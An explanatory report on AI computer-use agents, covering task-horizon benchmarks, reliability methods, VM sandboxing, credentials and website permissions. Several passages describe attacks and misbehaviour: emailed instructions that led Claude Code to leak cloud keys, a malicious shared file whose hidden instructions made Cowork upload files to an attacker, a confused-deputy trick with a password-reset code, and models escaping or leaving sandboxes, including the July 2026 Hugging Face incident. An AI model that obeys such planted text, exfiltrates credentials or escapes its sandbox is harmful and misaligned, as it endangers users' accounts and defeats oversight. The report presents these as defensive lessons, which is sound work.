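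Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's estimates for the best public models of February and March 2026. The 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and the 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says the range is so wide because the suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

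METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The doubling time was about seven months in the original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The working week is a rough figure because most of the human times in the new task suite are estimates.

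The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results with different assumptions about how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks hardly got harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time but got steadily harder beyond that. An agent whose horizon rises from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours.

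Ordinary work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons estimated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. According to Faisal, Naam put the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

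### Why computer-use horizons are shorter

These horizons mainly cover software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR compared different kinds of work and found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, science questions and maths. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind.

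For many of the agents, METR had only an overall score, so it assumed that success fell with task length as it does for software, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score. The results are uncertain, especially for OSWorld, where METR took task lengths from recorded demonstrations. METR suggested that poor clicking might explain part of the gap, since OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. Models have become much better at clicking since then.

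METR's method gives a rough update if we assume that every OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person the median 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate of 20.6% in June 2026 then corresponds to a horizon of about 20 minutes, and Claude Fable 5.1's 41.7%, on a modified version of the test, corresponds to about an hour. Both are far below a working week. Part of the difference arises because binary completion gives no credit for partly finished tasks, but a user who needs the whole job done correctly would apply much the same standard.

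### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

If an agent's chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of success at each step, and longer tasks have more steps, its success rate should fall exponentially with task length. METR notes that the philosopher Toby Ord made this point in 2025. In this model, each minute a human would need for the task carries the same risk of failure, so the 50% horizon works like a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

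METR's logistic curve falls more slowly on long tasks. It gives the chance of success on a task of length t as 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. METR's average β for software is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The table compares the two predictions.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, β = 0.6 |
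|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 86% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 65% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 23% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 14% |

The measured horizons fit the logistic curve better than a constant failure rate. With a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, while the logistic curve implies a ratio of five. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found a ratio of about five, and the estimates for early 2026 put it at eight. Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes also conflicts with a constant rate. At that rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 30 minutes would complete 95% of two-minute tasks but only half of 30-minute ones.

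GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every run, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks, so the horizon doesn't give its chance of success on each task near that length.

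Ord's reading can still fit METR's data if each task has its own constant failure rate, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the slower decline that METR sees. But this version is much less useful than the original. The time a job takes a person no longer determines the agent's chance of completing it, so a company would have to test the agent on its own jobs.

The choice of curve matters most when a job needs high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while the logistic curve gives one under four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

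### Keeping track of a long job

A model's context window limits how much text and how many images it can take in at once. Anthropic estimates that each screenshot uses 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so the screenshots from a 318-step run add up to between 320,000 and 570,000 tokens. An agent that reread every screenshot so far at each step would process more than 50 million tokens in total. That would cost over $500 at OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra of $10 per million input tokens, before any discount for input the model had already processed.

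Harnesses therefore use *compaction*, replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary. This saves tokens but can lose an amount or a condition that matters later. *ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk by keeping full details of the part of the job in progress and summarising only the finished parts. Its summariser also compares the agent's plans with stored advice about the website. On WebArena-Lite, the agent completed 72.6% of tasks with the summariser and 68.8% without it. The difference is about six tasks out of 165, which could easily be chance, and the runs were limited to 30 steps, so the result is weak evidence about jobs ten times as long.

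The stored advice made a larger difference. People reviewed the agent's failures on WebArena and wrote 52 short rules about how the benchmark's sites work, which took less than one person-day. Without the rules, the agent's score on WebArena-Lite fell to 65.4%. The same rules raised its score on the longer chores of WebChoreArena from 34.4% to 47.4%, although they weren't written for those tasks. The two benchmarks use the same sites, so a company could expect a similar benefit only where an agent returns to the same software.

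An agent can also write notes for itself. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can do this when one context window fills and another begins, so details don't pass through repeated summaries. It can also search the earlier windows for a requirement or result it didn't write down. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature and gave no figure for its effect. Notes and searches use extra tokens, and a search helps only if the agent realises something is missing.

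Newer models may need compaction less often. In an OpenAI test that involved finding one of eight similar items in 512,000 to a million tokens of text, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. A run of 318 screenshots would fit within that length, though finding text is easier than keeping track of a changing screen.

### Checking the work in time

GPT-5.5 usually stopped too early on OSWorld 2.0, so a check before submission could catch many errors. The agent can compare its result with each item in the original request, which takes a few more screenshots and some reading. The same model may repeat its original misreading when it checks, but reading the saved file with code would avoid that problem.

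Checking an agent's work during a long task, rather than only at the end, can make it more likely to succeed and leave it with much less work to redo. Suppose an agent succeeds on 99% of its steps, and a perfect checker examines its work at the end of a 318-step job. Letting the agent start again once raises its chance of success from 4% to only 8%. If the checker instead examines ten equal sections as the agent completes them, and the agent may redo each section once, the chance rises to 46%. The agent would repeat about a quarter of the work on average, whereas with a single check at the end it would nearly always have to redo the whole job.

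Real checkers are less reliable, and someone has to decide where each section ends. Wei and colleagues trained a small model to recognise when an agent had completed a meaningful part of a task. A stronger model then compared screenshots from before and after to check whether the agent was still doing what the user wanted. Measured against labels from GPT-5.2, the small model found 65% of these milestones, and 59% of its alerts were correct. A second small model for detecting stalls found 92% of the stalled stretches.

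This worked better than checking at fixed intervals. On WebArena-Verified, the agent completed 58.8% of tasks at $0.21 each, compared with 52.5% at $0.24 for the best fixed schedule. On OSWorld, it completed 58.2% at $0.05, compared with 55.1% at $0.07.

### Using a stronger model for the hard steps

Wei and colleagues used the same monitors to switch from a cheap model, which handled routine steps, to an expensive one when the agent stalled or failed a check. The table shows some of their OSWorld results.

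| Model or pair | Success | Cost per task | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B alone | 43.3% | $0.022 | 2.6 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 60.1% | $0.132 | 8.3 seconds |
| EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 | 4.5 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 58.1% | $0.881 | 6.4 seconds |
| EvoCUA-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 | 4.1 seconds |

Pairing EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 cost 61% less than using Kimi alone and lowered the success rate by about two percentage points. Kimi took over in 48% of tasks and carried out 41% of all steps. With the cost of failed attempts included, each completed task cost about nine cents with the pair and 22 cents with Kimi alone.

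The method makes long runs cheaper and faster, but none of the pairs did better than its stronger model working alone. The runs averaged about 25 steps, and Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the monitors also work over several hundred.

### Making several attempts

How much retrying helps depends on whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks. In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on its first attempt but only 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four. It kept failing many of the same tasks, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. GPT-6 Astra rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so retrying fixed most of its failures.

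These figures count a task as solved if any attempt works. A user also needs a way to tell which attempt worked, and the selector, usually another model, can choose wrongly. Agent S3 gained seven points on OSWorld by making ten attempts and selecting one, a modest improvement for ten times as many runs.

On long tasks, each extra attempt adds a lot of time or computation. Astra takes an estimated 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, so four attempts would take two hours and 40 minutes one after another, or 40 minutes on four separate machines. Either way, they would use about four times as many tokens as one attempt. Repeating only the section that failed a check uses fewer tokens than repeating the whole task, if the agent can undo what it did in that section.

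### Asking the user

More attempts can't supply information the agent doesn't have. If a request has two equally plausible meanings and the agent guesses, it will be wrong half the time, however accurately it carries out the steps. If a job requires two such guesses, the agent has a 25% chance of getting both right, so asking the user a short question may help more than a large improvement in the agent's reliability per step.

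Asking the user a question takes up their time and, if the agent has to wait for the answer, can delay the task until the user next looks at the screen. OpenAI tries to limit the delay by letting Astra ask a question in Codex and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, Astra makes a reasonable assumption on minor points but waits before consequential decisions. OpenAI hasn't published how much this raises completion rates, or how often Astra misjudges which decisions are minor.

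## Running the agent in a remote virtual machine

Some of an agent's mistakes will get past even a harness with careful checks, and the damage depends partly on which computer the agent is using. Many companies therefore run agents on remote VMs, which hold none of the user's files until someone copies them in.

### From a clean start to a wiped machine

Suppose a user wants an agent to prepare an expense claim from receipts in a folder on a laptop. The provider starts a VM from an *image*, a master copy of a disk with an operating system and ordinary programs but no personal data. The agent's computer therefore has nothing on it from earlier tasks.

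Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* describes a service of this kind, in which each customer has a pool of Windows desktops running in Microsoft's data centres. An agent checks one out for a task and returns it afterwards. Microsoft can set some up in advance so that the agent doesn't have to wait for one to start, and can charge by use instead of by the month.

The harness then runs the usual loop of screenshots and actions over the internet. According to Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview*, each session has its own address for these commands, and a screen-sharing function lets a person watch the agent work. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes a similar setup, with a remote browser that the user could take over at any point. The model and the programs run remotely, so the user can switch off their laptop while the agent works.

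The agent can't read the receipts on the laptop until the user copies them across or connects it to the folder. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a connection. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a cloud session requests files through the Claude app on the user's computer. The app gives access only to folders the user has connected, and the session can't reach them if the app is offline.

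The provider also limits which internet addresses the VM may contact, which is called *outbound network control*. All traffic from a Cowork cloud session goes through a proxy that allows only requests to approved addresses. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, and the agent can't reconfigure it. The session can't contact machines on the customer's internal network, and in large organisations sessions have no internet access until an administrator allows it.

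When the claim is finished, the provider keeps the results and wipes the machine. Cowork saves the session's files to the user's account and destroys the sandbox. Microsoft returns the desktop to its original state before another agent can use it. According to its documentation page *Agent session lifecycle*, the service also replaces any machine that fails a health check.

Some products keep part of the machine's state. ChatGPT agent's browser kept cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning user, unless the user deleted them. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). There is no obvious time to wipe an always-on agent's computer, so a damaged file or a changed setting could affect its work for weeks.

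### What the hypervisor enforces

A *hypervisor* is software that runs VMs on a physical machine and keeps them apart. It gives each VM a share of the memory and processor time, along with a simulated disk and network card. An agent with administrator rights inside a VM can delete the VM's operating system, but it can't open files on the physical machine or in another VM because the hypervisor doesn't connect the agent's VM to those disks.

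A container isolates programs less well than a VM because they share the host's *kernel*, the core of its operating system. Those programs can make hundreds of kinds of request to the kernel, and a flaw in how it handles any one of them could expose the host. A VM has its own kernel and makes far fewer kinds of request to the hypervisor, which leaves fewer places for such a flaw. But unlike a container, a VM has to start a complete operating system.

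Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes the version of Cowork that runs on the user's computer. Its VM has its own Linux kernel and can access only Claude's settings folder and the folder the user has chosen to share. Passwords stay in the computer's password store, outside the VM. Anthropic counts six main protections, four of which depend on the VM's operating system. The other two operate outside that system and would still hold if the agent took complete control of it.

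An agent that misunderstands "tidy up the receipts" can damage the originals in a shared folder, because the hypervisor doesn't check whether a change is sensible. Cowork therefore lets the user share a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deleting.

Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent inside the VM, but any failure during the VM's startup made Cowork unusable. It then moved the harness onto the user's computer and left only typed commands and Claude's own code inside the VM. Claude can now explain a problem to the user even when the VM has crashed. However, Claude now also edits files in shared folders and requests web pages outside the VM, where the app's permission system controls these actions. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the VM still contains any code that Claude runs. But the user now depends more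 on Anthropic's own software, and in Anthropic's experience its own additions have failed while the standard hypervisors have not.

### Four places to run an agent

Anthropic contains the agent differently in each of its three main products, depending on what the agent needs to access and how well the user can supervise it. Its chat app runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The container uses gVisor, which adds a layer between the container's programs and the host's kernel. Code in the container can't access the user's computer, so it can do little harm to that computer, but it also can't work directly on the files stored there.

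Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's own machine because it needs the user's files and programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that coding agents like this run commands with the same permissions as the user. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or went online. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then reduced the number of requests by 84% by adding a sandbox that confines changes to the project folder and blocks network access by default.

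An agent running on the user's own machine can expose the user's credentials, as a test in February 2026 showed. An Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague instructions to paste into Claude Code. They looked routine, but one step sent the colleague's cloud access keys to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to refuse it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have reliably prevented this, either by keeping the keys out of the agent's reach or by blocking the transfer.

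Many of Cowork's users don't write code and can't judge whether a typed command is safe, so Anthropic gave them a fixed boundary instead of relying on their approval. Cowork first ran in a VM on the user's computer and now runs in Anthropic's cloud by default. On individual plans, only tasks that began on the user's computer before 6 October 2026 still run locally. Anthropic calls the cloud environments isolated sandboxes but doesn't say whether they are VMs or containers.

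The table compares four places to run an agent. It leaves out online accounts that the user has logged the agent into, because an agent can misuse those from any computer.

| Placement | What a mistaken or hijacked agent could reach | What the user can undo | Speed | Privacy | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own desktop, as with Claude Code without its sandbox | All the user's files and programs, and the home or office network | Only what a backup or an undo command covers | No wait for a machine | Files stay on the computer, but the AI company receives whatever the agent reads | Files and programs are already in place |
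| A container on that desktop, as with Anthropic's sample system | The container, shared folders and usually the local network; the whole computer if the kernel has a flaw | Everything inside the container, but not changes to shared folders | Starts in seconds | Same as the desktop | The user has to install it, and it may lack the user's programs |
| A local VM, as with Cowork's original version | The VM, shared folders and, unless rules forbid it, the local network | Everything inside the VM, but not changes to shared folders | Has to start a full operating system and takes up memory | Same as the desktop | The computer has to stay on |
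| A remote VM, as with Windows 365 for Agents | The VM, files copied to it and any addresses the network rules allow | Everything inside the VM; the user's original files are untouched | A wait for a machine unless one is ready, and a short delay on each action | Copied files and work in progress are on the provider's servers | The user's computer can be off, but someone has to move files and set up programs |

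A local VM protects the user's other files about as well as a remote one. The remote VM's main security advantage is that it starts outside the home or office network, whereas a local VM may be able to contact printers, file servers and other people's computers. A connection back to the user's folders, such as the one Cowork's cloud sessions use, reduces this advantage because it may let the agent change the original files.

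An ordinary laptop can run only a few VMs, so remote VMs also make it easier to run many agents at once, as XLANG Lab does for its OSWorld tests.

Using a remote virtual machine slows most office work only slightly. Sending a click to a data centre and getting a picture back usually takes a fraction of a second, much less than the model takes to choose its next action. The delay matters more when something on the screen is moving.

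Using a remote VM instead of the user's own computer reduces privacy less than it first appears, because the model runs on the AI company's servers in all four arrangements. Screenshots of a confidential document therefore leave the user's computer even if the agent works on that computer. A remote VM also holds complete copies of files and everything the agent produces from them. If one company supplies the model and another the VM, the user has to trust both.

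Employers also lose some ability to see what the agent is doing. Many companies install security software on staff computers to detect suspicious activity, but it can't monitor activity inside Cowork's local VM or in Anthropic's cloud. Anthropic lets administrators collect records of what the agent did, but says that for local VMs these records don't replace live monitoring. Microsoft's service offers session logs and lets a person step in while the agent is working.

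### What a snapshot can restore

A harness can save a snapshot of the VM before a risky part of a job and restore it if a check fails. This makes it practical to redo one part of a long task, as long as the agent changed only things inside the VM.

Restoring a snapshot also erases good work done since it was taken. Microsoft resets shared cloud desktops for human staff the same way, according to its notice to administrators, which is reproduced in PUPUWEB's *Snapshot-based reset for Windows 365 Flex shared Cloud PCs*. The desktops return to the latest snapshot after each session, and staff lose anything they haven't saved in their user profile or in online storage. An agent's harness likewise has to copy finished files out before the reset.

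A VM protects the machines outside it, but restoring or wiping the VM can't take back an email the agent has sent, a payment it has made or data it has passed to a permitted site. If the agent submits the expense claim with the wrong amount, restoring a snapshot of the VM won't correct the claim in the employer's system.

If the only record of the submission was on the VM, restoring the VM may make the claim look unfinished, and the agent may submit it again. For jobs that change anything outside the VM, the harness needs to keep its own record of what the agent has sent, and the agent should check the outside system before it repeats a step.

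### What network rules let through

An agent with no network access can't email anyone or leak a file, but it also can't submit an expense claim. Most office jobs require access to at least a few sites, and the agent can do several things on each one. A rule that allows the user's webmail lets the agent search for receipts but also send them to a stranger, because both actions use the same web address.

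Anthropic learned this when an outside party reported a flaw in Cowork. A malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The VM worked as intended throughout, but the network check allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work.

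Anthropic now checks both where a request is going and whose session it belongs to, and rejects requests that carry anyone else's key. It now also treats approving a site as giving the agent access to every function the site offers, so an administrator has to consider what someone could do with all of them.

An agent also needs limits on what it can do in outside services. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a service and what it may do there. Its example is an agent for gym reservations whose permissions specified which booking function it could use, but not whose reservations it could act on. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have fixed this, because the agent was supposed to have access to the booking system.

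### How far to rely on the barrier

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI models with strong hacking skills had escaped a sandboxed test environment. This is direct evidence that a capable model can defeat a sandbox, though the conditions were unlike those of an ordinary office task. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had turned off safeguards that its products use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes most of the activity to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, was also involved.

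*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report describe OpenAI's response. OpenAI now requires high-risk code from its models to run in VM-based sandboxes. It controls network access in two separate layers, one at the sandbox and one in the wider group of machines, so a failure in one doesn't open the whole network. High-risk tests have no direct or indirect internet access and can use only a service that stores copies of web material. OpenAI is also restricting or replacing the internal services that sandboxes share.

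In its plan, OpenAI assumes that some of these barriers will eventually fail, so it is adding sensors to the host machines, decoys that raise an alarm when a model touches them, and automatic tests of whether the controls still work. Other monitors examine the models' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the most serious part of the incident. It made that estimate with hindsight, and some of the tools for stopping tests quickly were still in development when it published the plan.

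Such measures can slow or prevent useful work. OpenAI said in July that its immediate restrictions were slowing its research. An office user faces a similar tradeoff on a smaller scale, since every blocked site or unshared folder makes the agent safer but also rules out some tasks.

The best argument for sandboxes is that they work regardless of why an agent does something harmful. An agent in a VM without the user's tax records can't leak them, whether it has made a mistake, is following a careless request or is obeying an attacker. Methods that depend on a model's judgement always miss some cases. Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code, for example, fails to stop about 17% of the actions that go further than the user wanted.

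In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, blames the July incident on a design that was never suited to hostile code, not on sandboxing itself. Horatau points out that web browsers have long used sandboxes on the assumption that attackers will sometimes get through. Browser makers add further layers and monitoring to limit the damage, and OpenAI's new plan follows the same approach. Horatau's argument supports well-built sandboxes, but it gives customers little reason to trust a product just because it has one.

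Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxing methods because most sandbox products come with too little documentation for anyone to judge them. Anthropic acknowledges that better models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, and that Claude models have left a sandbox to finish a task. Companies may therefore need to retest a sandbox before using it with a newer model.

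Green (2026) raises a different objection in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* Willison quotes Green's warning that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through email, Slack or shared documents. Each agent's actions may look normal from inside its own sandbox while a harmful instruction passes from one to the next. Giving every agent its own VM doesn't prevent this if they share an inbox.

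## Which accounts and permissions the agent gets

Even an agent that can't escape its VM can empty a bank account if the user has logged it in to the bank. The bank makes the transfer on its own computers because the request arrives with a valid login. A VM limits which machines the agent can damage directly, but not what it can do through accounts with other organisations. The user has to limit that by choosing which accounts the agent can use and what it may do in them.

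### One login through a remote browser

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to fetch a flight receipt from an airline's website, which requires a login. Until August 2026, ChatGPT's cloud browser couldn't sign in to any website. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the agent now stops at the login page while a separate AI model checks where the login details would go and whether the page looks like a fake built to steal passwords. The user then gets a form and enters the username and password, by hand or with a password manager, plus a security code if the airline asks for one.

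The form sends these details straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model doesn't see them and that the company doesn't store them or use them for training. The browser passes them to the airline, which replies with a *session cookie* containing a long random code. The browser attaches the cookie to every request, and the airline treats whoever sends it as the user, without asking for the password again.

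The cookie stays in the remote browser, on the provider's machines. How long it keeps working depends on the website. Banks commonly end a session after a few minutes without activity, while shops and webmail services may keep one open for weeks. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* advises users to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive work. This deletes the browser's copy of the cookie, but the session may remain valid on the website, so logging out first is safer.

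If a user logs in to an airline's website in the agent's remote browser, the agent can use that login for later, unrelated tasks until the session ends. Someone else might also be able to use it without the airline password, either by breaking into the user's ChatGPT account and starting a new task or by copying the session cookie from the provider's machine.

### Ways to limit the agent's access

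The simplest way to limit an agent's access is to keep it logged out of the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* describes a logged-out mode in Atlas, the company's web browser, in which the agent ignores existing cookies. The agent can still compare prices or look up train times, but it can't read the user's webmail or order something with a saved card, even if a malicious page contains instructions to do so. It also can't do legitimate tasks that require a login, such as fetching a flight receipt from the user's email.

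A separate connection to one service can fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives the example of tracking a package with information from a connected email account and a public tracking page. The browser doesn't have to log in to anything, but the agent could type details from the user's email into a web form.

When a task needs an account, the user can take control of the remote browser and log in. ChatGPT agent takes no screenshots during this time, so the password stays out of the model's input. Once the user hands back control, the agent can do almost anything the user could do on that site. This method doesn't work for jobs that have to log in while the user is away. If the site ends the session overnight, the agent has to wait for the user, and OpenAI warns that it can't always resume where it stopped.

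Stored passwords avoid the wait. In September, Meta (2026) announced Muse, a personal agent that runs in its own cloud VM. Meta says the VM keeps the user's passwords in secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them. For purchases, a payment service can generate a card number that works only once. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers developers a similar method for access keys (*Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*, 2026). A program in the sandbox sends a request without the key, and software outside the sandbox adds the key before forwarding the request.

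An agent can't leak a password or key it has never received, so this method would have protected the cloud access keys in Anthropic's February test. But hiding a password doesn't limit how the agent uses it. If text on a web page leads the agent to order 40 kettles, the storage supplies the real password and the single-use card pays for them. The agent also can't log in while the user is away if a site requires approval on the user's phone at every login.

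Storing passwords this way also means trusting the company that runs the storage. Meta plans a version of the VM encrypted with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that the standard version doesn't give the same protection.

An employer can give the agent its own mailbox and expense-system account instead of access to the employee's. The employee forwards the relevant receipts, so the agent never sees the rest of the employee's mail. The employer can tell from the system's records which actions the agent took, and can close the agent's account without locking the employee out. Separate accounts work less well for personal errands. A new shopping account has none of the user's past orders or saved addresses, and an agent can't manage the user's savings from an account of its own.

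Some services offer narrower permissions within the user's account. Muse's users can let it read their email without letting it send any, and Cowork's users can share a folder as read-only. A permission can also expire, so that a connection the user has forgotten doesn't stay open for months. But an agent that can only read email can't answer it, and an agent whose permission expires during a job has to stop.

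An agent usually has to connect through an API to get narrow permissions. Logging in through the screen tends to give it much broader access. In a webmail session, for example, the agent can read, send and delete messages. If the software has no suitable API, a separate account with restricted rights may be the only way to limit what the agent can do.

A list of allowed sites limits where the agent can use its accounts. Developers can set Cloudflare's rules separately for each sandbox and change them, so they could allow a payment site only for the last stage of a job. The main drawback is that the agent can't do open-ended research, because nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* describes a setting that lets users choose sites whose pages ChatGPT can't read when it provides help and summaries. This can protect a site, such as a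 medical one, only if the user remembers to list it. On some sensitive sites, such as banks', the Atlas agent pauses to make sure the user is watching, so it can't work there unattended.

A user can combine several of these limits. For example, an agent preparing an employee's expense claim could have permission to read email but not send it, an account in the expense system that can draft claims but not submit them, and no access to other sites. The employee would check the draft and submit it. The agent could still enter a false amount or copy a private message into the draft, but it couldn't send either to the employer.

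### The confused deputy

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't ensure that it acts for the right person. A program becomes a *confused deputy* when someone induces it to use its legitimate authority for them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using a case from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, had permission to write files in a system folder that also held the company's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

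An agent with access to its user's email can be tricked into giving an attacker control of the user's other accounts. Suppose an attacker asks to reset the user's password at an online shop, and the shop emails the user a code. A web page that the agent is reading then asks for "the verification code we just sent you". The agent finds the code in the inbox and enters it on the page, and the attacker takes over the shopping account. The email service lets the agent read the message because the request comes from a valid session and the agent has permission. Neither check establishes whether the agent is acting for its user or for the attacker.

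Hardy's solution was to make users supply the authority along with the request. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would then have had no authority to pass to the compiler. An agent could get access to one message instead of the whole inbox. In CoSAI's gym example, it would get permission to change one member's reservations rather than general permission to use the booking function. Limiting access this way is harder for office work because people rarely know exactly what a job will require. A request to sort out last month's travel expenses might involve three emails or 30.

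Current products therefore also rely on AI systems to judge what the user would want. Websites can offer functions for ChatGPT to use. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that a website's instructions can't authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. ChatGPT reviews each use of these functions before it goes ahead. In Muse, a second agent, Sentinel, runs separately on the same VM and has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet.

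These checks can stop requests that fixed permissions would allow, but they can also be wrong about a request, just as the original agent can. Willison wrote about Atlas that he would not trust any browser agent until security researchers had attacked it thoroughly.

### How a website can recognise an agent

With each request, a browser sends a *user-agent string*, a line of text that names the browser and the type of device. An agent can identify itself there, but Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* points out that anyone can forge the string, so any program can identify itself as Safari on an iPhone. A cryptographically signed statement is better evidence because the website can verify who signed it, but a maker who wants an agent to avoid notice can leave the signed statement out.

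Websites also check for indirect signs of automation. A request from a data centre probably doesn't come from a person shopping at home, and software may click faster or more regularly than people do. An agent in a remote browser is therefore easier to spot than one in the user's own browser, which uses the home internet connection and the user's existing cookies.

Neither method settles whether an agent has to identify itself. In the United States, the main legal test so far is Amazon's dispute with the AI search company Perplexity.

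### Amazon and Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the resulting lawsuit by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon refused to allow this before Comet's release. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

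Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Amazon also objected that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers and didn't disclose when an agent was shopping. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Perplexity replied that the only relevant access was by Comet's users. According to the legal information site FindLaw, Perplexity also accused Amazon of caring more about the ads shoppers would no longer see than about security. Amazon denied this and said the assistant would make shopping on its site worse.

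Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon answered that Comet does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Neither comparison fits well, because Comet chooses where to click, unlike Safari, and works only when the user gives it a task, unlike a human shopper.

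On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, at this early stage, the judge didn't accept the user's permission as a substitute for Amazon's. According to Mondaq's summary of an earlier case involving Facebook, the Ninth Circuit appeals court similarly held that a site can withdraw another company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords.

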